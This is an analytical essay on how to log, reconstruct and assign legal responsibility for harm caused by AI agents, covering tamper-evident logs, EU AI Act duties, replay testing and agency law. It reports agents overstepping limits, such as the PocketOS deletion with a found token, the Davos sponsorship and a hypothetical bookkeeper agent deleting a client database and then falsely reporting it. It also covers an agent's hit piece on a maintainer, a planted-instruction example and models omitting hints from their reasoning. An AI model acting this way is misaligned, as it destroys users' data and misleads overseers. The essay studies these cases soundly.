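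A hash chain is not enough if nobody outside the firm has recorded its latest hash, because the firm can edit an entry, recalculate every hash after it and produce a consistent log. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. It also exposed none of their forks, in which a firm keeps two complete histories and shows a different one to each side.

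A digital signature on each entry makes the log hard for an outsider to forge, but the firm holds the key and can sign an altered version. An outside timestamp can expose such a change. The firm sends the log's latest fingerprint to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. If the firm later rewrites the log, the new fingerprint will not match the timestamped one. The service never sees the entries, so the client's data stays private.

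A firm can also publish its fingerprints in a public register or on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations because the parties need not agree in advance on whom to trust. They estimate that 100,000 log entries would cost $2.30 if the firm publishes one fingerprint per hundred entries on a low-cost network. They grant that a timestamping service or a public register may be cheaper and simpler where the parties can agree on one. Either seems good enough for most cases. The client in the bookkeeper's case had no agreement with the software firm, but a court can accept a timestamp from a reputable service that the client had never heard of. EU law also presumes that timestamps from officially approved services are accurate.

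A complete copy of the log held by another party protects against loss as well as alteration. If a storage failure destroys the log, a published fingerprint proves that the log existed but cannot restore it. The software firm could send each entry, as its system writes it, to storage that the bookkeeper's firm controls or to an independent custodian.

### Actions missing from the log

None of these methods helps if the agent's software never wrote the entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and chained and passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, lists four.

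Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the records that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over those records flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The hash chain missed them because it detects only changes made after an entry is in the log, and these records were wrong from the start.

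Zhao's remedy is a second writer, a system outside the agent's control that independently records the same actions. An investigator can then check each log against the other. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. In the bookkeeper's case, the database server would sign a receipt for the deletion, and the software firm could not prevent or alter that receipt. The second writer must be separate from the operator because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log run by the operator still requires everyone to trust the operator.

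A second system needs to record approvals too. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The chat record then proves only that the chat software logged a confirmation under that user's account.

A second system that keeps a log records only its own part of the task. The database server's log shows which account sent the deletion command, but not what the bookkeeper asked for. The gateway's log in Zhao's example doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account as the agent. Zhao would leave that question undecided and name the record that could have shown who sent it.

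### Records across several agents

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other companies' agents. Suppose the software firm's agent had passed the cleaning to a storage company's agent. Each company would have a log of its own half, perhaps with clocks that differ by several seconds. A deletion in one log might match any of a dozen requests in the other.

Investigators usually join such logs using a shared task number that travels with every request. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, calls the whole task a trace and each step a span. Every span carries the trace's number and the number of the step that led to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues add a safeguard by including the fingerprint of the first agent's request in the second agent's entry, along with the first agent's identity and the authority it passed on. If the software firm later changed its record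 of the request from "delete everything" to "delete the test records", the record would no longer match the fingerprint in the storage company's log.

Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that regulators should require records of handoffs between agents. Each record would list the agent that acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. One agent may choose another while the task is running, so no human selects the combination and a deployer may not know which agents took part. Without these records, an injured party will struggle to show which company's agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. Srinivasan would also require a verifiable identity for each agent, since even a perfect log is of little use if it cannot connect an action to a developer.

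The case for requiring records is stronger when a task involves agents from several companies than when it stays within one. A company has a reason to keep a log that might clear it, but it cannot make another company's agent keep one, and if one company keeps no log, the record is incomplete for everyone. A mandate would burden small developers, and each handoff record could reveal one company's methods to another. Limiting the requirement to actions that spend money, delete data or affect outsiders would reduce both problems. Even complete records may not let anyone divide the blame precisely, because harm can arise from two instructions that were each reasonable alone.

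Investigators will often have to assemble the record from whatever exists. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. The evidence in that case might include configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, GitHub comments and the platform's logs, each in a different format.

### Present duties and standards

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known duty to log what an AI system does. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, or to monitoring the system after sale and in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance: when each use began and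 ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

These duties do not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) records that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to start on 2 August. The regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives late standards as one reason for the delay. Recital 39 adds that if a system of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, companies may keep selling it without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly.

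Under the Act, the software firm that sells the agent would be a "provider", and the bookkeeper's firm, which uses it at work, would be a "deployer". Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months unless other law requires otherwise, whereas Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years, as the software company Flux Point Studios explains. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers' logs. Ben, a writer for the software vendor Grepture, points out that nobody can reconstruct records for a period when they weren't logging. Logs kept for only six months could be gone before a client sues. In England, for example, a client generally has six years to sue in negligence, and might not discover a deleted archive until the annual accounts are due.

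Of the two draft standards behind Article 12, the international one supplies the technical specification and the European one fits it to the Act, as Adam Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) suggests that a log entry include a timestamp, source, event type, severity level and the data itself. It lists user requests, their outcomes and human interventions among the events that trigger logging, and it has a clause on third-party access. Smith reports that this standard had reached the final-draft stage by early June 2026, while Zhao found the European one still awaiting approval in late September.

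The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), shows that the Act's purpose is very different from dividing a loss. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to verify that it ran as approved and within its intended purpose. Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. One provision concerns attribution. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, companies must keep logs until the harm "can be identified and attributed". But deleting a business client's database would probably fall outside the draft's definition of harm, and a general office agent would probably not be high-risk anyway.

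The software firm mostly decides the format of the log for the bookkeeper's agent. OpenTelemetry publishes common names for model calls, tool calls and agent steps, which would at least let an outside expert read the file. But its guidance has been to leave out the text of prompts and answers unless the operator chooses to include it, so a log in a standard format may still lack the instruction the agent was given. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that such tools assume that the operator is cooperative and can change the log.

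### What cars record

Road vehicles have had comparable records for much longer. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and Germany's Road Traffic Act also require cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey to record whether the driver or the system was in control.

| Rules | What the car records | For how long | Who may read it |
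|---|---|---|---|
| American event data recorder rules | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belts and airbags, traditionally from five seconds before a crash | Until a later event overwrites it, or permanently if an airbag deploys | The owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order, with some exceptions. |
| EU event data recorder rules | Similar data, with nothing that identifies the car or its owner | Much the same | National authorities, for accident research and vehicle approval |
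| UN Regulation 157 | When the automated system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | Until the memory is full, after which new entries replace the oldest | National law decides |
| German Road Traffic Act | Time and position when control changed, when the system asked the driver to take over or when it had a fault | Six months, or three years after an accident | Authorities on request, and third parties who need it for a claim |

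In December 2024, American regulators adopted a longer window of twenty seconds before the crash, recorded at ten readings a second. This would capture more of the driver's behaviour, but an event data recorder still mainly shows how the car moved. The control records are closer to what people need to settle a dispute over an AI agent, because they can show whether the person or the machine was driving. Line 2 of the bookkeeper's log is useful in a similar way because it records that the agent could delete files without asking.

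A car can save its data when a crash suddenly changes its speed. Deleting the wrong database produces no such signal, because the command succeeds like any other, so an agent has to record continuously and someone has to decide later what to keep. The German retention rule is a sensible model for this. A short default period limits how much personal data is stored, and a much longer one begins once somebody reports a loss.

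The rules on access to recorded data also differ more than the data itself. The EU requires crash recorder data to be anonymous and reserves it for research, while German law gives claimants access to recorded data. Article 12 of the AI Act specifies what a system must be able to record but gives an injured client no right to read the records.

### The costs of a full record

The basic record takes little processing time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, their full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, so a task of 10,000 actions would need roughly five megabytes. Copies of every document and screen would take far more space. Logging also adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down, according to ISO/IEC's draft, which would have companies choose which events to record based on risk.

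Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of the bookkeeper's agent would contain clients' names, invoices and perhaps the database password, and a thief would find all of it in one place. Data protection law may also require a company to erase personal details, which seems to conflict with a chain that nobody can alter. The usual solution is to encrypt the contents and store them separately from the fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears the contents but keeps each row's place in the chain, so the remaining entries can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues achieve something similar by destroying the encryption keys, although they leave open whether this counts as erasure under European data protection law.

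The same encryption can protect trade secrets. A software firm may want to keep its system prompt from rivals, and a model company may want to hide how its safety filters work. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own key, so an investigator who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every entry in it. A court could also let an independent expert read the system prompt in confidence and check it against the fingerprint from the day of the task.

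Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the model company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. These terms are reasonable for a law firm or hospital, but they remove a useful second record. If the software firm's log and the bookkeeper's memory disagree about what the model produced, the model company has nothing to check them against. It could keep a signed fingerprint of each exchange instead of the text. This would let a party that had saved the text prove it was genuine, but would not help a party that hadn't saved it.

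The party that designs the log may also be the party at fault. A software firm can protect itself without forging anything. It can record every click by the user in detail but omit its own default settings, or log that a warning appeared but not that it was in grey type at the foot of the screen. Yao would count missing or self-serving logs as evidence of defective design, which gives firms some reason to keep better ones. An agreed list of fields to record would help earlier, because gaps would be obvious before anyone suffered a loss.

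### Models on the user's own machine

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open model and run it with free agent software. The model's developer then receives no prompts or answers and may not know that the user exists. The user controls the log, the clock and the signing key, and can switch recording off. The AI Act's retention duty for providers would not apply here, since it covers only logs under the provider's control.

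If the bookkeeper's agent had run this way, the client's database server would still have recorded the login and the deletion command. But there would have been no independent record of the instruction, the system prompt, the settings or the file that contained the password. The user might also have modified the model, for example by training it to delete things without asking first. A fingerprint of the model file could show whether it matched the developer's release, but only if the user had kept the file and could prove it was the copy that ran.

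Special hardware could provide some of that proof. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the recording software in a protected area of the processor, which would produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running. A database server could refuse commands from any agent that lacked such a statement. This could keep unrecorded agents out of other people's systems, though a user could still run one at home. In the bookkeeper's case, the stolen password alone would not have been enough to open the client's database.

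## Finding the step at which the task went wrong

The harmful step, the action that directly produced the loss, is easy to find in the bookkeeper's log. At 14:03:58 the agent sent a command to delete "client-live", and the server carried it out one second later. The reason the agent sent that command is much harder to establish. The cause could be the bookkeeper's wording, the software firm's settings, the file with the password or the model itself. An investigator usually works backward from the harmful step and checks at each line whether the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

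### Yao's four questions

Yao offers courts four questions that they can answer from the log:

- Did a human set a goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means connect to an end?
- Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step crosses one if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, has legal consequences or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

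The answers help sort the step into one of three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each operation and decides what to do with the result, as with a calculator. In collaborative planning, the person usually sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, but the roles can be reversed. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something that no human asked for. Yao gives the example of a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, which is drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies.

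The distinction between collaborative planning and drift matters most, because Yao would apply different legal rules to each. An agent that chooses an unauthorised means to the user's goal is still engaged in collaborative planning. It drifts only if no logged chain connects the goal to the harmful step, or if it takes up a new final aim that nobody put to the user. Crossing a high-risk boundary does not change how the step is classified, but it means that the agent should have asked first. Yao classifies the step rather than the whole incident, so a single task can begin as planning and end as drift.

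| Question | Answer in the bookkeeper's case |
|---|---|
| Did a human set a goal? | Yes. The bookkeeper's account sent the instruction at line 1. |
| Does a chain of means connect it to the deletion? | Probably. Deleting a database is one way to clear out records, but the log does not show why the agent treated "client-live" as test data. |
| Was the deletion within the agent's permissions? | No. Line 2 let the agent delete files only in the shared folder. |
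| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes. It permanently deleted an outsider's data and requested no approval. |

This looks like collaborative planning with an unauthorised means, but a lawyer could argue that it is drift because nothing in the log connects *test* records to a live database. The result depends on whether the court describes the goal as "clear out records", which covers the deletion, or "clear out test records", which doesn't. A court can't determine which description to use from Yao's questions.

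### Planted instructions, faulty tools and wrong settings

Yao's questions focus on exchanges between the user and the agent, so they are less helpful when the problem started elsewhere. Suppose an outsider had added a sentence to "setup-notes" telling any agent that read the file to delete "client-live" as part of a clean-up. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The log would show a series of steps leading from the bookkeeper's goal to the deletion, and the step would still count as collaborative planning, even though it depended on the outsider's instruction. To detect this, an investigator has to read everything the agent read before the harmful step and find out who could have written it.

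A faulty tool can also make a sound decision look like a bad one. Comparing the action the model proposed with the command that ran should show whether the tool or the decision was at fault.

Wrong settings are easier to miss because they may be in place before the task begins. Confirmation before deletion was already off when the bookkeeper's task started, so an investigator who looks only for a bad action will miss it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a similar example. An employee asks an agent to resolve a customer complaint and wants only a draft reply. The company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the agent discloses private information, the employee's request explains very little of what happened.

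### The Davos sponsorship

The agent that agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos ran on Tasklet, an automation platform from the startup Shortwave. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated copy of the *New York Times* report, identifies the user as Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company. He gave the agent the job one evening in January and woke up to a bill he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

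Heyneman had set a goal, and sponsorship is a plausible way to get a speaking slot. The agent made a large financial commitment while he slept. Yao therefore treats the case as collaborative planning, provided the log shows that the agent chose the sponsorship as a way to get him to Davos.

The report says that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions, but it doesn't quote them. He may have told the agent not to spend anything, or never mentioned money. The report also doesn't quote the negotiation or anyone on the Swiss side, so it is unclear whether the agent's messages created a binding contract. Andrew Lee, Shortwave's founder, told the newspaper that a user might let an agent draft any number of emails but not let it send any unchecked. The log would need to include whether Heyneman had that option and, if so, who had turned it off.

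### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second database deletion that Mallett described happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It closely resembles the bookkeeper's case. According to Brinsa, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

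PocketOS and Railway agree on which step caused the harm. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the command in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X as lifeof_jer. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, printed the same command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

There is also good evidence that the command took effect at once because Railway's 48-hour recovery window covered deletions through its website but not through its API, the interface that other programs use. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that disappeared around 13 April, before the PocketOS incident. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway later recovered PocketOS's data and stopped the API from deleting volumes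 immediately.

Why the agent deleted anything is much less certain. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". He said that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains, and would never have stored it if anyone had known it could delete live data.

PocketOS's written rules forbade the deletion, but the token allowed it. It seems better to judge the agent's permission by the rules and treat the token as a separate cause. Otherwise an agent would gain authority from every password it happened to find, and the bookkeeper's agent would have had permission to delete the client's database.

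Brinsa uses the incident to test a remark by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. In September 2026, Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. PocketOS's agent doesn't quite fit that description, because it broke its written rules while staying within the access it had.

### The article about a software maintainer

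In February 2026, an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a minor performance improvement. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* explains that Shambaugh closed the submission in line with a policy requiring human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

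The article, the rejected code and the times of the agent's public actions are all on record. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh used GitHub data to show that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The article appeared eight hours into that period. This is strong evidence that software did most of the work, but a person could still have sent one hostile instruction and left the agent to run unattended.

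The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement that The Shamblog reproduced. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication. One line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", seems to contradict this denial, but a "not" is presumably missing.

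No independent record of the operator's private messages is available to check this against. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The agent's configuration file included the line "Don't stand down", but the operator did not know when it had appeared, and the agent could edit the file.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are personal estimates, but he gave evidence for each. For instance, the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that different authors wrote them. But the operator was anonymous and could have invented the whole account.

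Yao thinks the task began as collaborative planning and shifted towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, but this is debatable. Shambaugh described the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the article was a means to the operator's goal of getting fixes into scientific software, and under Yao's rule an unauthorised means is not drift. However, *Two Hours of War*, a follow-up post by crabby-rathbun (2026), listed a plan to "build a case for AI contributor rights" among its next steps, which suggests a new aim. The article could have served both purposes, and Yao's test doesn't clearly resolve such a case.

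### Amazon's outage

In mid-December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services had a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error, though insiders blamed the outage at least partly on an AI agent. The *Financial Times* report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

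Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

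The two accounts are compatible. A badly configured role may have made the deletion possible, while Kiro chose to carry it out. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that a competent engineer would have. Finding out would require comparing how Kiro and human engineers handle the same fault with the same access. In its statement, Amazon doesn't describe what Kiro did, but says it has since required peer review for access to live systems, which would help against either cause.

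### Replaying the task

An investigator can test rival explanations by repeating the task in a copy of the original environment, where it can't do real damage. For the bookkeeper's task, this requires the same model version, system prompt, settings and files, and a copy of the database as it was before the deletion. The investigator then changes one factor at a time and sees whether the loss still happens. Lawyers would call this a "but for" test, in this case of whether the client would have lost the database but for the password in the shared folder.

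Suppose the investigator in the bookkeeper's case runs each version twenty times, with these results.

| Change | Runs that delete the client's database |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| The instruction names the folder of test records | 2 of 20 |
| Nobody has saved the password in "setup-notes" | 0 of 20 |
| The agent must ask before deleting, and the bookkeeper refuses | 0 of 20 |
| The agent must ask before deleting, and the bookkeeper approves without reading | 14 of 20 |
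| The client has a separate backup | 14 of 20, but each deletion costs $20,000 instead of $100,000 |

Six runs left the database intact even though the investigator had changed nothing. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, and one different choice early on can lead the agent to open a different file. Engineers can switch off this deliberate randomness, but small differences in how the servers group and round their calculations can still alter the output. Since the accident, the text of a web page may also have changed, an outside tool may return a different result, or the company may have withdrawn the version of the model that ran.

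A single rerun therefore proves little. If the agent deletes the database in 14 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true deletion rate is about 46% to 88%. If it deletes the database in none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The case for the password as a cause is stronger than its row in the table suggests, because the server would refuse a login without one.

The investigator can also restart the task partway through. They could give the model exactly what it had received up to line 4, when it logged in to the database, and repeat this many times to see what it does next. If it nearly always sends the deletion command, the task had in effect already gone wrong by the time of the login. If it rarely does, chance played a larger part in the original deletion.

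Replay cannot rank the causes it finds. Removing the password or refusing the confirmation would each save the database, but neither result shows which party deserves more blame. Replay can also miss a cause. If a second file had contained the same password, removing it from "setup-notes" might have changed nothing, because the agent could have used the other copy. And the result of a replay with the confirmation gate switched on depends on a guess about what the bookkeeper would have clicked.

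### Causal graphs

A causal graph represents each event or decision as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a version for courts called the Operational Agency Graph, which maps people, organisations and AI systems together. It also includes three observable features of each AI system: goal-directedness, which stands in for intent; predictive processing, for foresight; and safety architecture, for the standard of care. Mukherjee and Chang treat these features as evidence about the humans behind the system.

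In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request looks too general to count as an order to infringe copyright, and nobody can sue the bots. The graph is meant to trace the harm back through both layers of software to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped it.

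In the bookkeeper's case, the instruction led the agent to search for records to delete, and a password someone had saved let it log in. Together, these led to the deletion command, which might have been stopped by a check that the software firm's default setting had removed. The missing backup mattered only after the deletion, when it made the loss so expensive. The difference between what caused the deletion and what made it expensive will matter when the parties divide the costs.

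Mukherjee and Chang want the graph to help apportion culpability as well as trace it, but its arrows don't show how much blame to assign for each step. Whoever draws the graph decides where it begins, so the software firm might start with the bookkeeper's vague instruction, and the bookkeeper with the firm's decision to leave confirmation off.

### Automated failure attribution

Agents can produce logs far longer than the bookkeeper's, so researchers have tried using language models to find the error. The standard benchmark is Who&When. According to *DeFA* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others by an algorithm. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake.

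Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2025, tested three ways of using a model as the investigator. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, while the best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so these figures are a historical baseline and don't show what is possible now.

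*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because one agent may act many times in a run. The bookkeeper's task had only one agent, so a method could name the right agent every time without reading the log. Scores that accept near misses can be just as easy to pass. *DeFA* also reports whether a guess falls within three steps of the right answer, and in the bookkeeper's seven-line log, a guess of line 4 would always pass.

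Researchers also disagree about how to define the step at which a task went wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several steps meet this definition, the benchmark's convention is to choose the earliest. In the bookkeeper's case, that could be when the agent opened "setup-notes", a harmless-looking action that it had permission to take. This convention makes scoring possible, but a court has no obvious reason to follow it.

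*ReCast* (2026) describes a much larger successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Each is a successful run that failed once a single error was inserted, so the cause is much more certain than when a human annotator judges it afterwards. But real accidents often have several causes, as the PocketOS deletion did. Inserted errors can also leave clues, so *BLADE* (2026) removed data that gave away their locations. It also tested methods without giving them the correct answer to the task, which is closer to the position of an investigator who has only the log.

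*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for more than one reasonable view of the cause. Its benchmark has 289 expert-labelled cases and a scoring method designed for failures with ambiguous causes. This approach probably suits legal disputes better. Repeated runs are also a sensible precaution, because the model doing the investigating can give different answers to the same question. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) averages its results over three runs.

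For now, these tools seem most useful for showing a human investigator which lines to read first. Even a perfect score would leave much of the legal question unanswered, because "responsible agent" in these benchmarks means a piece of software. The tools look for a mistake made during the run, but the person who saved the password and the firm that switched off confirmation both acted before it began.

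### The agent's own explanation

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent what had happened. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that it also said it had not understood what it was doing. Many headlines called this a confession, but a language model produces such an explanation from the conversation and patterns in its training data. Asking an agent why it broke the rules already implies that it did. The explanation may still be correct, but confirming it requires the log and a replay.

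Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives after being accused of causing harm, but it can still leave out the real cause. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. By 2026, stronger models could solve harder problems with little or no visible reasoning, which leaves investigators less evidence to examine.

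Written reasoning can still suggest what to test. If the bookkeeper's agent had written that "client-live" looked like an old test database, the investigator could rename the database in a replay and see whether the deletions stopped. Written reasoning can also show that a warning was available. If the agent had written "this may be live data" four seconds before the deletion command, the software firm would have to explain why its system had not reacted to those words, even if they did not reflect the model's real reasons.

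## Judging the user and the business that put the agent to work

Even when a court knows which command destroyed the client's database, it must decide whether the bookkeeper or the software firm is legally responsible. It could treat the AI agent's act as their own, or find that they were careless themselves. The first approach draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Lawyers also call such a person an agent, but "representative" avoids confusion with the software.

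### What the user authorised

A representative has actual authority to do what the principal asked and whatever else the task can reasonably be understood to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who must send a document overnight for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The principal didn't name a courier, so the assistant may choose one, and may reasonably pay $95 instead of $75 for a more reliable service. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the extra $50. If an AI agent overspent in the same way, someone else would have to bear the $50, because the agent can't owe anything.

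Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to look for authority in a user's commands, settings and permission switches. It adds that a user who has repeatedly let an agent perform a type of task may have implicitly authorised it. That seems right only if the type is narrow and the user knew what the agent was doing. If the bookkeeper's agent had cleared out test files every Friday for a year, that would be good evidence that it had authority to delete test files, but no evidence that it had authority to delete a live database.

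Apparent authority protects outsiders when the principal's own words or conduct lead them to believe, reasonably, that the representative may act. The Davos organisers could argue that Heyneman let his agent negotiate in his name, but they would still need to explain why that made a commitment of 24,000 francs look authorised. A seller who has seen a signed mandate for $600 can hardly claim to have believed that a purchase at $640 was authorised. The doctrine does not help the bookkeeper's client, who never dealt with the agent or relied on its authority.

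A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits. Lawyers call this ratification. Someone who finds that an agent has bought the wrong printer and installs it anyway has probably ratified the purchase. The bookkeeper did not ratify the deletion by reading, or even welcoming, the agent's report that it had removed the old test records. The report was false, so the bookkeeper did not know what the agent had done.

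An agent can stay within the user's limits and still act improperly. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human representative who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Here the fault lies with the company, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

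### Employee or contractor

Authority matters most for contracts and payments. When a worker injures someone or destroys something, the hirer's liability usually depends on whether the worker is an employee or an independent contractor. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, but someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's. The usual way to tell them apart is the control test, under which a worker is an employee if the hirer controls how the work is done, or has the right to, and a contractor if the hirer specifies only the result.

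Yao argues that a user who sets only the goal resembles someone hiring a contractor. Heyneman asked for a speaking slot or some meetings, and the agent chose whom to contact and what terms to offer. On this view, the user should not automatically be responsible for harm caused by the agent's choice of means. Responsibility should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom, much as if it had equipped a contractor with dangerous tools. A user who controlled the means, or knowingly approved them, loses this protection. The bookkeeper seems to qualify for it, because the bookkeeper wrote six words and the agent chose the file, the password and the command.

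The obvious difficulty is that software is not a legal agent. Riedl and Desai point out that the legal relationship requires the representative to agree to act under the principal's control, and that a human representative who misbehaves faces penalties that software does not. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law, a summary that American courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If that is right, the control test cannot apply, because only one party is acting. Judge Smith reasoned similarly when he treated Perplexity's shopping agent as the customer's tool. Yao accepts that AI systems are not full legal partners and uses the old doctrines to identify the facts that matter. That is a fair reply, but an analogy that only picks out relevant facts cannot also establish the contractor rule's conclusion that the hirer doesn't pay,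 which needs a separate argument.

The control test also covers the right to control, which a user may have without exercising it. The bookkeeper could have stopped the agent, and perhaps could have required it to ask before each deletion, which sounds more like an employer than a contractor's customer. But users can't see much of what governs an agent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the developer as a third person in the relationship, whose safeguards and system prompt operate behind the user's instruction. A user's right to use a setting should count for little if they have never heard of it. An engineer who wrote the product's permission rules may therefore be in the position of an employer, and the bookkeeper using the same product in that of a customer.

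The most serious objection, I think it is fair to say on the client's behalf, is about money.

We tolerate the contractor rule partly because the injured party can sue the contractor, who is often insured. If the agent is the contractor, the rule removes the user as a defendant without providing another. Yao makes the developer or deployer the defendant instead. It would be simpler to treat the software firm as the contractor, since it sells the service and uses the agent to perform it. The client then has a company to sue, and the analogy no longer depends on the legal status of software. This approach fails when someone downloads a model and runs it alone, but that user has nearly all the control anyway.

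Someone who hires a true contractor can still be liable for harm. The law holds hirers liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent contractor, and for certain duties and dangerous kinds of work where responsibility can't be delegated.

Yao applies the doctrine of frolic and detour to autonomous drift, in which the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it. An English judge held in 1834 that a master is liable when a servant makes a detour while driving on the master's business, but not when the servant is "going on a frolic of his own". Yao considers a companion chatbot that moves towards encouraging self-harm to be on a computational frolic. In Yao's view, the user is then no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the departure.

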